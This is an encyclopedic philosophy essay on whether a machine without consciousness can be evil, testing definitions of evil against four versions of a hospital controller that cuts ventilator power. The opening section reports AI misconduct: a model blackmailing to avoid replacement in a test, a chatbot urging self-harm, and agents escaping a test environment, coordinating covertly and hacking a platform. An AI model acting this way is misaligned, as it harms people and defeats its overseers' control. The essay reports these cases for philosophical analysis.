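# Can a machine without consciousness be evil?

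## The question and the cases that test it

Whether a machine without consciousness can be evil is a question in moral philosophy that involves theories of evil and blame as well as the philosophy of mind. People also argue about it in everyday life, because chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do things that would look wicked in a person. Some people call such a machine evil. Others answer that a rope, a poison or a runaway trolley can kill somebody without being evil, that nobody thinks a mosquito or a wolf is evil either, and that the same is true of a program that feels nothing.

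A dispute in Ted Gioia's newsletter, The Honest Broker, is fairly typical. *As AI Gets Smarter, It Acts More Evil* collected news reports of a model that resorted to blackmail in a test to avoid being replaced, a chatbot that encouraged a journalist to harm herself, and a version of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok that talked like a Nazi. Hundreds of readers replied, and a follow-up, *Why Is a Bot Like a Gentlemen's Club?*, reported their main defences: AI has no agency, it has no intention, and only humans are capable of evil. Gioia dismissed these as word games. He wrote that companies advertise their products as agents and that bots pursue goals, which he takes to be much the same as intending something. He added that Stalin and Mao killed people for what they saw as the common good, and so did evil without intending it. That example is weaker than it looks, since both men intended the killings,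 whatever they thought of them. One reader still objected that AI "isn't a moral agent" and that the point matters because it turns attention back to the people who are. Another posted Grok's own response on the subject, which began from the premise that evil implies intent.

In *Why AI Agents Lack Morality Despite Their Complex Behaviour*, Genende describes an incident that came to light in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment and coordinated on a message board their makers did not know about, and about 700 of them went on to hack the AI platform Hugging Face. Genende compares the agents to the goring ox of ancient Jewish law and blames their makers. Mattingly (2026), in *Crossroads*, asks whether a program with a mind of its own might "sin", or do something evil "just for the hell of it".

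People who say that AI cannot be responsible usually say that it lacks something. Wilby (2023) observes in *Sinful AI* that some name consciousness, others intentionality or free will. Wilby also thinks it would be doubly wrong to call a machine's destruction of humanity merely a bad outcome, and he asks what more there is to say. The answer depends on which of these features matters and why, and several of the terms involved have more than one meaning.

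### Cause, fault and blame

"Responsible" is the most confusing of these terms because it can mean morally or causally responsible. To be morally responsible is to be properly open to praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral responsibility* (2008) describes someone who comes across a car accident and may deserve praise for saving a child from the burning car, or blame for not using a phone to call for help. To be causally responsible is to have brought an outcome about. Each kind of responsibility can occur without the other. Rainfall, another of the encyclopedia's examples, is causally responsible for the vegetation that follows it but isn't open to praise. The bystander who doesn't call for help is open to blame, although he did nothing to cause the crash.

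"Fault" is ambiguous in the same way. A fault in a brake is a defect, meaning that the brake falls short of what its makers designed it to do. When people say that a crash was the mechanic's fault, they mean that the mechanic is to blame. It is easy to slide from "there was a fault in the system" to "it was the system's fault", which sounds like an accusation even when the only evidence for it is a broken part. A lawsuit over a chatbot may allege both that the product was defective and that the company that released it is to blame.

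### Experience, access and sentience

A being has phenomenal consciousness, or experience for short, when there is something it is like to be that being. For example, a person who sees a square on a page has an experience, because the square looks a certain way to them. Sentience is narrower, since it is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as a toothache. Many writers use "consciousness" and "sentience" interchangeably, but seeing a square need not feel good or bad, so a being could in principle have experience without sentience.

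A system has access consciousness when information is available to it for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not it feels anything. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an access-conscious state as, roughly, one that is poised for direct control of thought and action. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) illustrates access without feeling with a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that works exactly as a human does but experiences nothing. When the zombie touches a hot stove, information about the burn is available to it, and it screams and pulls its hand back, but it feels no pain.

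In the ordinary philosophical sense, an agent is something that acts. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. Of these agents, only people can deliberate on reasons. Semler defines a moral agent, roughly, as an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions. An ordinary adult qualifies, but on Semler's view a toddler does not yet, because toddlers can act but lack moral concepts.

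A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count morally, such as a newborn baby. Philosophers have traditionally taken moral agents to be a subset of moral patients. Semler points out that a non-conscious moral agent might be an exception. If only beings with experience can be patients, such a machine would be open to blame, but nobody could wrong it. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue against the idea that experience determines moral standing. They claim that a system with no experience could in principle have the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which are enough for personhood in John Rawls's political theory.

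In this report, a "non-conscious machine" is one stipulated to have no experience, whatever else it can do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make the same stipulation because they want to avoid the controversy over machine sentience, which shows no sign of ending. People close to the technology disagree about it too. Mattingly discusses a *New York Times* report that Anthropic, in private meetings with religious scholars, argued that its model Claude could be conscious. If an existing system turns out to have experience, the argument below does not apply to it.

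### The argument under test

Spelled out, the reply that such a machine cannot be evil has five premises.

1. Only what is morally responsible for what it does can be evil.
2. Only moral agents are morally responsible.
3. Moral agency needs both intention and moral understanding.
4. Intention and moral understanding need experience.
5. The machine has no experience.

So the machine cannot be evil.

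The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all five premises has to accept the conclusion, provided the words keep the same meanings throughout. "Evil" has to refer to the morally worst acts and characters. In the broad sense, anything bad is evil, including a storm, and premise (1) would be false. "Responsible" has to mean morally responsible in both places, and to "need" something has to mean being unable to exist without it. Semler warns against mistaking what is common for what is necessary. Humans often feel something when they weigh moral reasons, but that alone does not show that a being that felt nothing could not weigh them.

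On Semler's definition, premise (2) is nearly true by the meaning of the words, and premise (5) is true by stipulation. The other premises are open to dispute. Gioia would reject premise (1) because he defines evil as the negation of good, which sets a very low threshold and does not mention responsibility. Some philosophers of AI would reject premise (3) and propose more inclusive criteria for moral agency. Semler considers those criteria highly revisionary, so she keeps the demanding ones and argues against premise (4).

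Premise (4) is stronger than the argument requires. Moral agency on this account takes both intention and moral understanding, so the conclusion would follow if either of them needed experience. A critic therefore has to show that a being without experience could have both. Among the opponents Semler surveys, Friedman and Kahn hold that intentionality requires the experience of psychological states, while Rodogno holds that understanding moral wrongness requires moral emotions. Semler accepts that she has to meet a demanding standard, and goes through the capacities in turn: action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

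Premises (3) and (4) together yield what Semler calls the consciousness requirement, the claim that nothing without phenomenal consciousness can be a moral agent. Refuting premise (4) would defeat this argument for the requirement, but there might be others. Some theories make responsibility itself depend on emotions, and Semler concedes that her case will not convince people who hold them. The requirement concerns what can be a moral agent at all, which is a broader question than whether someone who has experiences must be aware of a particular act to be responsible for it. People often press the brake without noticing and can be to blame for doing so carelessly, but this does not show whether something that never experienced anything could be to blame for its driving.

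Some who accept the conclusion also reach it on grounds other than experience. The Vatican (2025), in its note on artificial intelligence *Antiqua et nova*, holds that humans are moral agents and machines are not, citing freedom in making decisions, acceptance of their consequences, and conscience. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute requires freedom of choice and self-reflection, and notes that we do not morally blame sharks. Sceptics often combine several grounds. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, lists what they find missing from present systems: consciousness, intentionality, a grasp of morality, and the capacity to act for a reason instead of just happening to conform to it. If a machine can have the last three without consciousness, a sceptic who relies on them has an objection to present systems but not to non-conscious machines as such.

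Imagining a zombie, a being that acts like a person but has no experience, does little to settle premise (4). *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that if a being without experience could, at least conceptually, have the full human range of reasoning, intention and reflection, then those capacities do not logically presuppose experience. A defender of premise (4) will deny that the zombie has those capacities, because on that view it produces the same words and movements as a person with no intentions or understanding behind them. The paper itself allows that observation alone cannot settle whether experience is part of being a complete moral agent. Any test case therefore has to describe what the machine can do in terms that both sides accept.

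### One hospital controller in four versions

The rope and the wolf are poor tests of premise (4). A rope has no experience, but it also has no beliefs or goals, so we cannot tell which lack makes it innocent. A wolf very probably does have experience, and people still do not call it evil. A more useful test leaves out experience throughout and adds the other capacities a few at a time.

Imagine a hospital that uses an automatic controller to manage its electricity supply and keep the bill down. One night the price of power jumps. The circuit to the intensive care ward goes dead, six ventilators stop, and the six patients on them die. The hospital saves $42. Four accounts of the controller fit these events, and in all of them it experiences nothing.

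In version A, a switch fails because a worn contact gives way. The software sent no command to cut the circuit, so the saving is a coincidence.

In version B the system minimises cost, and its model of the building represents circuits, loads and prices but not patients. It treats the ventilator circuit as a load, like the corridor lighting. It switches the circuit off because that is the cheapest action available, and every component works as designed.

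In version C the system represents the deaths but gives them no weight. For each action *a* it computes the extra cost of electricity, *c(a)*, and the expected number of deaths, *d(a)*. It picks the action with the lowest value of *c(a) + w·d(a)*, where *w* is the price in dollars that the formula puts on a death. Leaving the ventilators on scores 42, and cutting them off scores 6*w*. Any *w* above $7 would have kept the power on, but in this version *w* is zero. The formula therefore reduces to cost alone, and version C always makes the same choice as version B when given the same options and prices. They differ only in what they represent, so any moral difference between them has to come from that.

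In version D the system can explain why cutting the power is wrong, and it cuts the power anyway. If asked beforehand, it can say that six people will die, that none of them has agreed to it, and that $42 comes nowhere near justifying it. The explanation changes with the facts, so it is not a stored message. If the ventilators were idle, the system would not object to switching them off. The information that the act is wrong, and why, is available to the part of the system that selects actions, not just to a separate program added to version B, so version D has access consciousness of it.

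Semler's zombie closely resembles version D. It has harmed someone, can explain why that was wrong, and might offer to compensate the victim. Semler says that the zombie *knows* it did wrong, but a defender of premise (4) would reject that word. In a separate paper, Semler goes further and supposes future AI systems that have every capacity needed for moral agency but no experience. Version D is a weaker supposition, because it can explain the wrong but may or may not understand it. Similarly, saying that version C "represents" the deaths means only that something inside the system stands for them and varies with their expected number. Version C may or may not intend them.

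If a human engineer cut the power for the same $42, with the same explanation ready, most people would consider the engineer a clear candidate for evil. Unlike version D, the engineer would have experiences, though perhaps none related to the patients.

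## What it takes for an act or an agent to be evil

The argument depends on the narrow sense of "evil", which covers only the morally worst acts and characters. *The Concept of Evil* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) points out that in the broad sense even a toothache or a harmless lie is an evil.

The broad sense divides into moral and natural evil. Moral evils result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents, and natural evils, such as hurricanes, do not. The deaths of the six ventilator patients are evil in the broad sense whichever version of the controller was running. Whether they are a moral or a natural evil depends first on the people involved. In version A, where a worn contact gave way, the deaths are a moral evil if a technician negligently skipped an inspection. If nobody could have caught the wear, they are a natural evil. Someone can therefore call the outcome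 evil without making any claim about the controller. They can also do so when they call it an "artificial evil", a category some philosophers have proposed for harm done by machines. McGinn, in *The Uniformity of Evil*, would drop the broad usage. He writes that a child's death from cancer is horrible but not evil, and that "natural evil" is an oxymoron.

### Harm, intention and missing concern

People who define evil in the narrow sense disagree about what separates it from ordinary wrongdoing. In *A Conception of Evil*, Formosa (2008) sorts their answers into those based on the victim's harm, the perpetrator's psychology, bystanders' horror, or a combination of these. Many of the definitions and objections below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evil. Todd Calder, who wrote the entry, also defends his own definition, and several of the objections are his.

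Claudia Card emphasizes the harm to the victim. Her 2002 definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Atrocity Paradigm*, requires a foreseeable harm that somebody culpably inflicts or tolerates, and that deprives others of what they need for a tolerable or decent life. Whether a life is tolerable depends on the standpoint of the being who lives it, so the definition seems to require experience, but only in the victim. In 2010 Card replaced "culpable" with "inexcusable", according to the same journal's review of *Confronting Evils*, and defined evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs".

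Card left the perpetrator's motives out on purpose, because she wanted a theory that would help relieve the suffering of victims. In a 2001 article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, she says that the wrongdoing can be negligent, reckless or "callous from indifference". None of these requires the perpetrator to feel anything. Versions C and D of the controller both cause deaths that they represent in advance. Version B has no information about patients, so it could not have foreseen what would happen to them. If that version involves an inexcusable wrong, whoever put life support under its control committed it.

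Formosa objects that harm alone cannot distinguish evil from other wrongs. He imagines Dave, who normally never drinks but gets drunk on hearing that his closest friend has died, and then drives home. His driving makes another car swerve into a tree, killing a family of five, and the next day he is overcome with remorse. Dave is culpable and the harm is immense, but many people would hesitate to call what he did evil. Formosa concludes that the perpetrator's state of mind matters too. He defines an evil act as a wrong that makes the perpetrator at least partly responsible for ending or wrecking somebody's life, and that deserves our strongest condemnation once we have considered everything relevant, including the perpetrator's feelings. Laughing at the victim makes a verdict of evil more likely, and immediate remorse makes it less likely. Cold indifference also makes it more likely, so a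 perpetrator does not need to feel anything in particular to qualify.

Luke Russell defines evil with almost no reference to psychology. According to the definition quoted in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books' review of *Being Evil*, an action is evil if it is a wrong that does extreme harm to at least one victim and the wrongdoer is fully culpable for that harm. A second clause covers acts suitably connected to extreme harm that may never happen, which would include a bombing that the police prevent. On this view, evil is just very serious culpable wrongdoing. Calder (2013), in *Is Evil Just Very Wrong?*, argues that evil differs in kind from other wrongdoing. For Calder, the difference is an intention. If it were a feeling, a machine without experience could not do evil.

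On Calder's account, an evildoer desires significant harm to a victim for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if things are no better with the goal achieved and the harm done than with neither. Saving $42 is clearly an unworthy goal when it kills six people. Calder also counts someone as desiring the harm if they desire a state of affairs that cannot occur without it. This matters for version C because nothing in its formula favours deaths. It selects a dead circuit, and the patients die if the circuit is dead while they depend on it.

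Taken literally, the same clause would also apply to version B, which selects the same dead circuit. Calder's account of evil character, however, requires the agent to believe, correctly, that the harm will follow, or to be someone who would believe it if not for self-deception. Version B has no such belief and is not deceiving itself. Whether version C desires anything is a further question about intention, but Calder's wording does not require a desire to feel like something.

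Other definitions depend on what the evildoer lacks. Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond helps explain Eve Garrard's. The child's need is so urgent that keeping your clothes clean is no longer a reason to do anything. In Garrard's terms, the need "silences" the concern about clothes. An evildoer cares about her clothes and gives the child's need no weight at all. Formosa quotes Garrard's description of an evildoer as unable to "hear the victim's screams as significant". Version C models this almost literally, since its formula multiplies the expected number of deaths by zero.

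Critics think Garrard's definition is too narrow, because it does not count it as evil when a man feels a slight pull towards saving the child but still decides to keep his clothes clean. Suppose the controller's formula set *w*, the price it puts on a death, at $5 instead of zero. Cutting the power would score 30, which is still lower than the 42 for leaving it on, so the system would still cut it. The same six people would die for the same saving. But their deaths would now count in the formula, so nothing would be silenced, and on Garrard's definition the act would not be evil.

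Adam Morton holds that an act is evil when it results from a "strategy or learned procedure" that lets a person deliberate without the barriers that should exist against harming or humiliating others. Apart from the word "person", this could describe badly designed software. It might even describe version B, which has no safeguard against harming patients, though Morton means barriers against *considering* harm, and version B cannot consider it.

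According to Matthew Kramer, quoted in De Wijze's *Small-Scale Evil* (2018), every evil act has "sadistic malice or heartlessness or extreme recklessness" behind it, is connected to severe harm, and has no significant extenuating circumstances. Sadism involves pleasure, but either of the other two would be enough. If heartlessness is a lack of concern for the victim, version C has it. But Kramer also writes of "utter disdain" for somebody's humanity, and disdain may have to be felt, so his definition can be read as including or excluding version C.

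### Definitions that require pleasure

Hillel Steiner defines evil acts as "wrong acts that are pleasurable for their doer". No version of the controller could do evil on this definition, however many people it killed and however well it could explain what was wrong with killing them. A reward signal would make it more likely to repeat a choice, but would not give it pleasure in the ordinary sense, which is something felt. McGinn's 1997 definition, on which an evil character "derives pleasure from pain and pain from pleasure", also rules the machine out.

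The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out standard objections to both definitions. Some are meant to show that pleasure is not enough for evil. A person who enjoys telling a white lie does nothing evil, and a man who is horrified to find that other people's pain pleases him deserves pity. These cases do not show that a machine without consciousness can be evil, because pleasure might still be necessary for evil.

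The relevant objections concern perpetrators who feel no pleasure. A serial killer who tortures and kills people without enjoying it still seems to be doing evil. Against McGinn, Calder describes someone who routinely runs down pedestrians out of indifference, feeling nothing, and who still seems to be an evil person. I think most readers would agree with him about both cases.

The driver sees the road and hears the impact, so he has experiences even if he has no feelings about the people he hits. His case is good evidence that evil does not require pleasure, but it cannot show that a being with no experience at all could be evil.

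De Wijze gives pleasure a smaller role in his defence of small-scale evil. He describes a voyeur who secretly gloats over somebody's suffering without adding to it. He thinks this is evil because of the perverse pleasure, whether or not it is connected to severe harm. He may be right, but that would show only that pleasure can make an act evil, not that evil requires it. He thinks vindictive and cruel motives can also make an act evil.

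In *The Uniformity of Evil*, McGinn defines evil as the intentional destruction of the good, without mentioning pleasure as he did before. He explains in a note that his earlier book was about the psychology of evil. The new definition requires an agent to have the concept of goodness, which is why he doubts that animals are capable of evil. He also says there is always some shame about evil actions, which would bring a feeling back in, but shame is not part of the definition. Versions C and D would probably fall outside the definition for a different reason. McGinn says an act is evil only when destroying something good is an end in itself, and the controller cuts the power to save money. That restriction fits badly with one of his own examples, an administrator who ruins an innocent professor to advance her own career.

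The table below applies each main definition to the controller. Its entries rest on three assumptions, made for the sake of argument: that representing a death can count as foreseeing it, that selecting an action can count as intending or desiring it, and that a machine without experience can be morally responsible. "Yes" means only that the version of the controller in question meets the definition's other conditions.

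| Definition | What it requires | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Foreseeable, intolerable harm from an inexcusable wrong | No: it could not foresee the deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Calder | Desire for significant harm, or for what brings it, for an unworthy goal | No: it has no belief about harm | Yes | Yes |
| Garrard | Reasons that should override all others have no force | No: it does not represent those reasons | Yes: deaths have zero weight | Only if its reasons against the act have no weight |
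| Morton | A procedure without the barriers against harm that ought to be there | Unclear: it cannot consider harm | Yes | Yes |
| Kramer | Sadism, heartlessness or extreme recklessness, connected to severe harm | No: it has no information about the danger | Yes, unless heartlessness has to be felt | Yes, unless heartlessness has to be felt |
| Steiner | Pleasure in doing wrong | No | No | No |
| McGinn (1997), on character | Pleasure in others' pain, and pain in their pleasure | No | No | No |
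| Russell | Extremely harmful wrongdoing with full culpability | No: it is not to blame for its ignorance | Yes | Yes |

The third assumption is especially generous to version C, which represents deaths but not right and wrong, and so may well have an excuse. Version D is the stronger candidate for evil under Card's and Russell's definitions, if its explanations amount to understanding.

### Whether evil needs malice

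People who say that a machine cannot be evil sometimes mean that it bears nobody any ill will. The best-known argument that evil does not require ill will comes from Hannah Arendt, who reported on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the transport of Jews to the camps. She found no monstrous motives in him. She wrote that "sheer thoughtlessness", which she distinguished from stupidity, predisposed him to become one of the greatest criminals of the period.

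Formosa points out that such a bureaucrat is not ignorant either. He knows very well what awaits the people he transports and does not let it worry him. He directly intends an efficient transport system. Version B is therefore a poor comparison, since it has no information about its victims. Version C is a better one because its calculation includes the deaths, but they make no difference to the result.

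Version C still differs from Eichmann because it cannot reflect on its formula. Susan Neiman, quoted in the Blog of the APA's *What Do We Do When We Talk about "Evil"?* (2022), describes thoughtlessness as "the refusal to use reason as we should". Eichmann is to blame for not thinking about what he was doing because he could have done so, but Version C has no such ability to refuse to use. Version D can produce the relevant reasons, which makes it more like someone who could have reconsidered the act. But an agent that can explain exactly why an act is wrong is hardly thoughtless, so neither version quite fits what Arendt had in mind.

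Some philosophers deny that thoughtless evil is possible. Marcus Singer (2004), in *The Concept of Evil*, says that evil deeds must come from evil motives, meaning the will to do something horrendously bad, and that nobody can do evil by accident or through thoughtlessness. He also says that a terrible act is not evil if the agent neither intended the harm nor could reasonably have foreseen it, which seems to allow that harm the agent foresaw but did not want could be evil. John Kekes also requires malevolence, but his examples of what moves evildoers include faith, ambition and boredom. Formosa replies that a person acting from faith is not malevolent in any normal sense of the word.

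I find Arendt's side more convincing. Suppose an official like the one she describes knowingly sends thousands of people to their deaths because he wants to do his job well. It would be strange not to call him evil just because he does not hate them. So a machine's lack of hatred does not show that it cannot be evil. This argument holds even if Arendt was wrong about Eichmann himself, or wrong to suggest that ordinary people can be regular sources of evil, which some philosophers dispute.

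### Evil acts and evil characters

An agent can do something evil without being evil. Formosa defines an evil person as an unreformed person who repeatedly commits evil acts, or at least intends to. Someone who does evil once, in a moment of weakness or frenzy, does not meet this definition. By this standard, one night at the hospital would not make even a human engineer an evil person.

Some accounts of evil character, such as McGinn's, require repeated evil feelings, while others require repeated evil actions or motives. Most philosophers who write about evil character think a disposition toward these is enough, even if the person seldom gets the chance to act on it. This could make nearly everyone count as evil, because Stanley Milgram's experiments suggest that most people would give a stranger potentially lethal electric shocks if a researcher told them to. Russell therefore counts people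 as evil only if they are strongly disposed to do evil when nobody is deceiving, threatening, coercing or pressuring them.

Version C has a very strong disposition of this sort. Given the same options and prices, it would cut the power every time without being threatened. It fits less well with another proposed condition, that an evil character is extremely hard to change. An engineer could reform version C by changing the price it puts on each death from $0 to $8, since six deaths would then total $48 and outweigh the $42 saving. But Calder rejects that condition, arguing that a capricious person who does not care whether he is disposed to do evil can be as evil as one whose character is fixed.

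Formosa's account does give feelings a role in how someone stops being evil. He discusses Laurence Thomas's fictional Nazi who escapes to America, makes millions, gives the money anonymously to Jewish charities and lives like a pauper for over fifty years. Formosa thinks such a man may no longer be evil, because he has felt guilt, shame and remorse and acted on them. A machine without consciousness could change its behaviour just as completely, but it could not feel remorse. If it had ever been evil, it is hard to see how it could count as reformed on this account.

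Daniel Haybron says that to be evil is to be consistently out of line with the good to a morally significant extent. Even very bad people rarely meet this standard, since most of them are kind to somebody, and Haybron admits that perhaps not even Hitler would. Version C is never moved by the good at all, but a stone isn't either, which suggests that lacking good motives counts against something only if it is the kind of thing that ought to have them.

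### The condition that the definitions share

That further condition is moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is "universally accepted" that an action is evil only if whoever performs it is morally responsible for it. Hurricanes and rattlesnakes cannot do evil, however much harm they cause, because they are not moral agents. "Universally" is fair for philosophers writing about evil in the narrow sense, but not for everyday speech, where Gioia and many others apply the word to machines without asking about responsibility.

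A moral agent also has to be responsible for the particular act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that evildoers must act voluntarily, intend or foresee their victim's suffering, and lack a moral justification. This list does not include conscious experience, and conscious people can fail to meet the conditions. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man shoots into some bushes with no reason to think that anyone is there, and hits somebody hiding in them. His ignorance excuses him because he is not to blame for it. Susan Wolf has argued that even a torturer may not be responsible if, like her imagined character Jojo, he was raised by his father, a ruthless dictator, to see nothing wrong with torture and so cannot judge that it is wrong. Philosophers also disagree about whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do.

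Formosa writes that evil is not a foundational concept, because a theory of evil presupposes an account of right and wrong and an account of responsibility. This supports the first premise in the previous section, that only something morally responsible for what it does can be evil in the narrow sense. It also means that, pleasure-based definitions aside, a theory of evil cannot settle by itself whether a non-conscious machine could be evil. Someone who thinks it never could has to show that it could never be morally responsible, by appeal to intention, moral understanding or some other requirement of responsibility.

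*Evil and Agent-Causal Theism* (Davis, 2019) defines evil as essentially involving a conscious, rational agent who freely and deliberately causes or permits significant harm for an unjustifiable end. But Davis appeals to freedom to explain why we do not blame clocks. He borrows the philosopher Samuel Clarke's example of a clock with intelligence and perception. It would feel its weights moving its hands, but it would not be responsible for telling the wrong time, because it could not do anything else. If Clarke is right, experience is not sufficient for responsibility, but the example gives no reason to think it is necessary.

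### Whether to keep the word

Some philosophers would rather stop calling anyone evil, human or not. These evil-sceptics would keep "right" and "wrong", but they object that "evil" suggests demons and dark forces, which do not exist, and that it explains nothing. Phillip Cole discusses the murder of James Bulger, a two-year-old whom two ten-year-old boys tortured and killed. Other boys with similar backgrounds do not do such things, and people call the killers evil to explain the difference. Cole thinks this either blames the supernatural or admits that the act is a mystery. He prefers to look at what makes atrocities possible, such as a collective tendency to dehumanise others.

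The last complaint is that the word "evil" is dangerous. If evildoers are monsters whom nothing can change, we seem to have little choice but to lock them up or kill them. George W. Bush's talk of an "axis of evil" probably made peaceful relations with Iraq, Iran and North Korea less likely.

Defenders of the word "evil" answer all these objections. Card says that if the risk of ideological abuse were a good enough reason to give up a concept, we would probably have to give up "right" and "wrong" too. Garrard thinks that calling an act evil can partly explain it by identifying the sort of motive behind it. Garrard and McNaughton add that ordinary people use the word competently in entirely secular settings, and that it picks out the acts that fill us with moral horror. *A Defence of Evil Scepticism* (2013) replies that a sceptic can account for moral horror without any concept of evil agency.

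Wilby (2022), in *The Thin Moral Concept of Evil*, argues instead that "evil" is a superlative, related to "bad" and "wrong" roughly as "huge" is to "big". Calling something evil places it at or beyond the extreme of wrongness but conveys almost nothing about the psychology behind it. This answers the complaint about demons well, because using a word with so little descriptive content does not commit anyone to believing in them. Accepting this view means conceding much of the complaint about explanation, but Wilby thinks the word is still useful for directing our attention and response to the worst things that happen.

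The sceptics' point about explanation is particularly strong for machines. We know that version C cut the power because it gave no weight to a death. Calling it evil would not help anyone predict what it will do next or repair it. But if the word is useful for condemning people, its failure to explain a machine's behaviour is no reason to drop it altogether. Dropping it would also leave open whether the controller in version D had done something terribly wrong and was to blame for it.

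## Artefacts that cause harm: tools, defects and "artificial evil"

Cyanide, a rope and a trolley with failed brakes can each kill somebody, and nobody blames any of them. Only the trolley is defective. Cyanide has the same effect whoever administers it, and a rope that strangles someone may be as sound as one that holds a climber. Saying that the trolley's brakes "should have worked" means that the passengers were entitled to expect them to work, not that the brakes neglected a duty.

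Version A of the hospital controller resembles the trolley, because a worn contact cuts off the ventilators. In version B, the same six patients die even though every component works as designed. It is still a terrible decision to connect life support to a program that represents only circuits, loads and prices.

### Whether tools are neutral

Many people think that artefacts are morally neutral. A knife can cut bread or a throat, so on this view anything good or bad about it comes from the person using it. People often make the same point about weapons with the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends this view in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), edited by Peter Kroes and Peter-Paul Verbeek. He argues that values belong to people and that we cannot find them in an object by inspecting it.

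In *Just an Artifact*, Bryson and Kime similarly argue that the real dangers of AI are the same as those of factories, weapons and political systems, namely carelessness or malevolence in the people who control them. A computer worm may use so much processing time that other programs stop working, but Bryson and Kime write that it no more intends this "than a bomb intends to destroy a city".

A bomb is hard to reconcile with the view that tools are neutral. It has no intentions, but its designers built it to destroy things, so it is not equally suited to good and bad uses. Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a less obvious case. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about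 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and thousands of farm workers lost their jobs. Winner does not think that anybody plotted this, but the machine gave large growers an advantage no matter how considerate its drivers were.

Verbeek argues that artefacts also affect how people see a situation and what they do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes his phrase "active mediators" and gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ordering their results.

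These replies refute the claim that an artefact has no moral significance apart from its use, but they do not show that an artefact can be to blame. Version B is not neutral, because it would prioritise lower electricity costs over patients in any hospital that connected ventilators to it. That is a reason to redesign it and ask who approved it, rather than to blame the system itself.

Bruno Latour goes further and treats artefacts as agents. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014), another chapter in the Kroes and Verbeek volume, discusses Latour's example of a speed bump. A police officer and a speed bump can both enforce a limit of 30 miles an hour, and Latour calls both agents. In 2004, Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson similarly counted the speed bump as a moral agent. They pointed out that a speed bump has the function of slowing cars, whereas a pothole just happens to slow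 them.

Brey replies that the designers and traffic controllers, not the speed bump, intended the car to slow down. We also cannot argue with a speed bump, as we can with a person; we can only build it, alter it or take it away. He prefers to call the speed bump and the pothole "moral factors", meaning things that help determine a morally significant outcome. The speed bump is an intentional factor and the pothole an accidental one. This also seems a better description of version B, because it includes the controller's part in the deaths without suggesting that the controller did anything blameworthy.

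### Johnson's moral entities

Johnson later adopted a middle position. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She takes five conditions from contemporary action theory. Behaviour counts as an action, and so is open to moral evaluation, only if it meets all of them:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an "intending to act".
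2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on a being that it can harm or help.

Johnson thinks computers meet conditions (2) to (5) without much difficulty. One of her examples is a signal that turns off a life support machine, which is almost exactly what happens in the hospital. But she says computers fail condition (1) because they have no mental states, and that even if they had some, they would not have intendings to act, because these arise from an agent's freedom.

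Johnson still distinguishes computers from rocks and storms. A running computer behaves from necessity, as a storm does, but people created and deployed it intentionally. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute, and she thinks moral evaluation should cover all three. She expects this to remain true however independently future systems behave, because they will still be products of human decisions.

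That prediction may be right, but it does not show that such systems could never be agents. Children are also products of human decisions, and a sheepdog bred solely to herd sheep still has aims of its own. Johnson's case therefore has to rest on condition (1), where she appeals to freedom. A being with experiences could also lack freedom, so this is not an argument that intention needs experience.

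### Artificial evil as a third kind

In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) define an evil action, roughly, as one that severely and unnecessarily damages, or could damage, the welfare of whatever it affects. An action can be evil even if the agent doesn't intend the damage and the victim doesn't feel it. They avoid the word "harm" because it suggests a victim with a nervous system, and they think evil can be done to programs and data as well. Destroying a useful database could therefore be evil even if nobody ever missed it.

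Floridi and Sanders introduce "evil" as a term for extreme moral wrong, but they also shorten their definition to "any patient-unfriendly message", where a "message" is an action and a "patient" is whatever it affects. The shorter version would include trivial damage. Neither version mentions responsibility, so both fit the broad sense of "evil" much better than the narrow one.

They then sort the sources of evil by whether they are natural or artificial and whether they are autonomous. An autonomous agent has some control over its own states and pursues its own goals without others directly intervening. People and animals are natural and autonomous, while floods are natural but not autonomous. Among artificial sources, robots and software viruses are autonomous, but traffic and pollution are not. Moral evil comes from natural, autonomous agents that are responsible for it. Natural evil comes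 from things like floods, and from people and animals who are not directly responsible for what they do. Artificial evil comes from any artificial source, autonomous or not. One of their examples of artificial evil is a monitor that restarts during an operation because its software conflicts with other programs.

The obvious objection is that artificial evil is just moral evil, because the machine's makers are responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders accept this for pollution and other things that depend directly on human behaviour. But they compare the maker of an autonomous machine to a parent. Parents may share the blame for what a child does, but the child's wrongs do not normally become theirs. They also compare such machines to pets, which can do damage but lack the intentionality, intelligence and freedom that responsibility requires.

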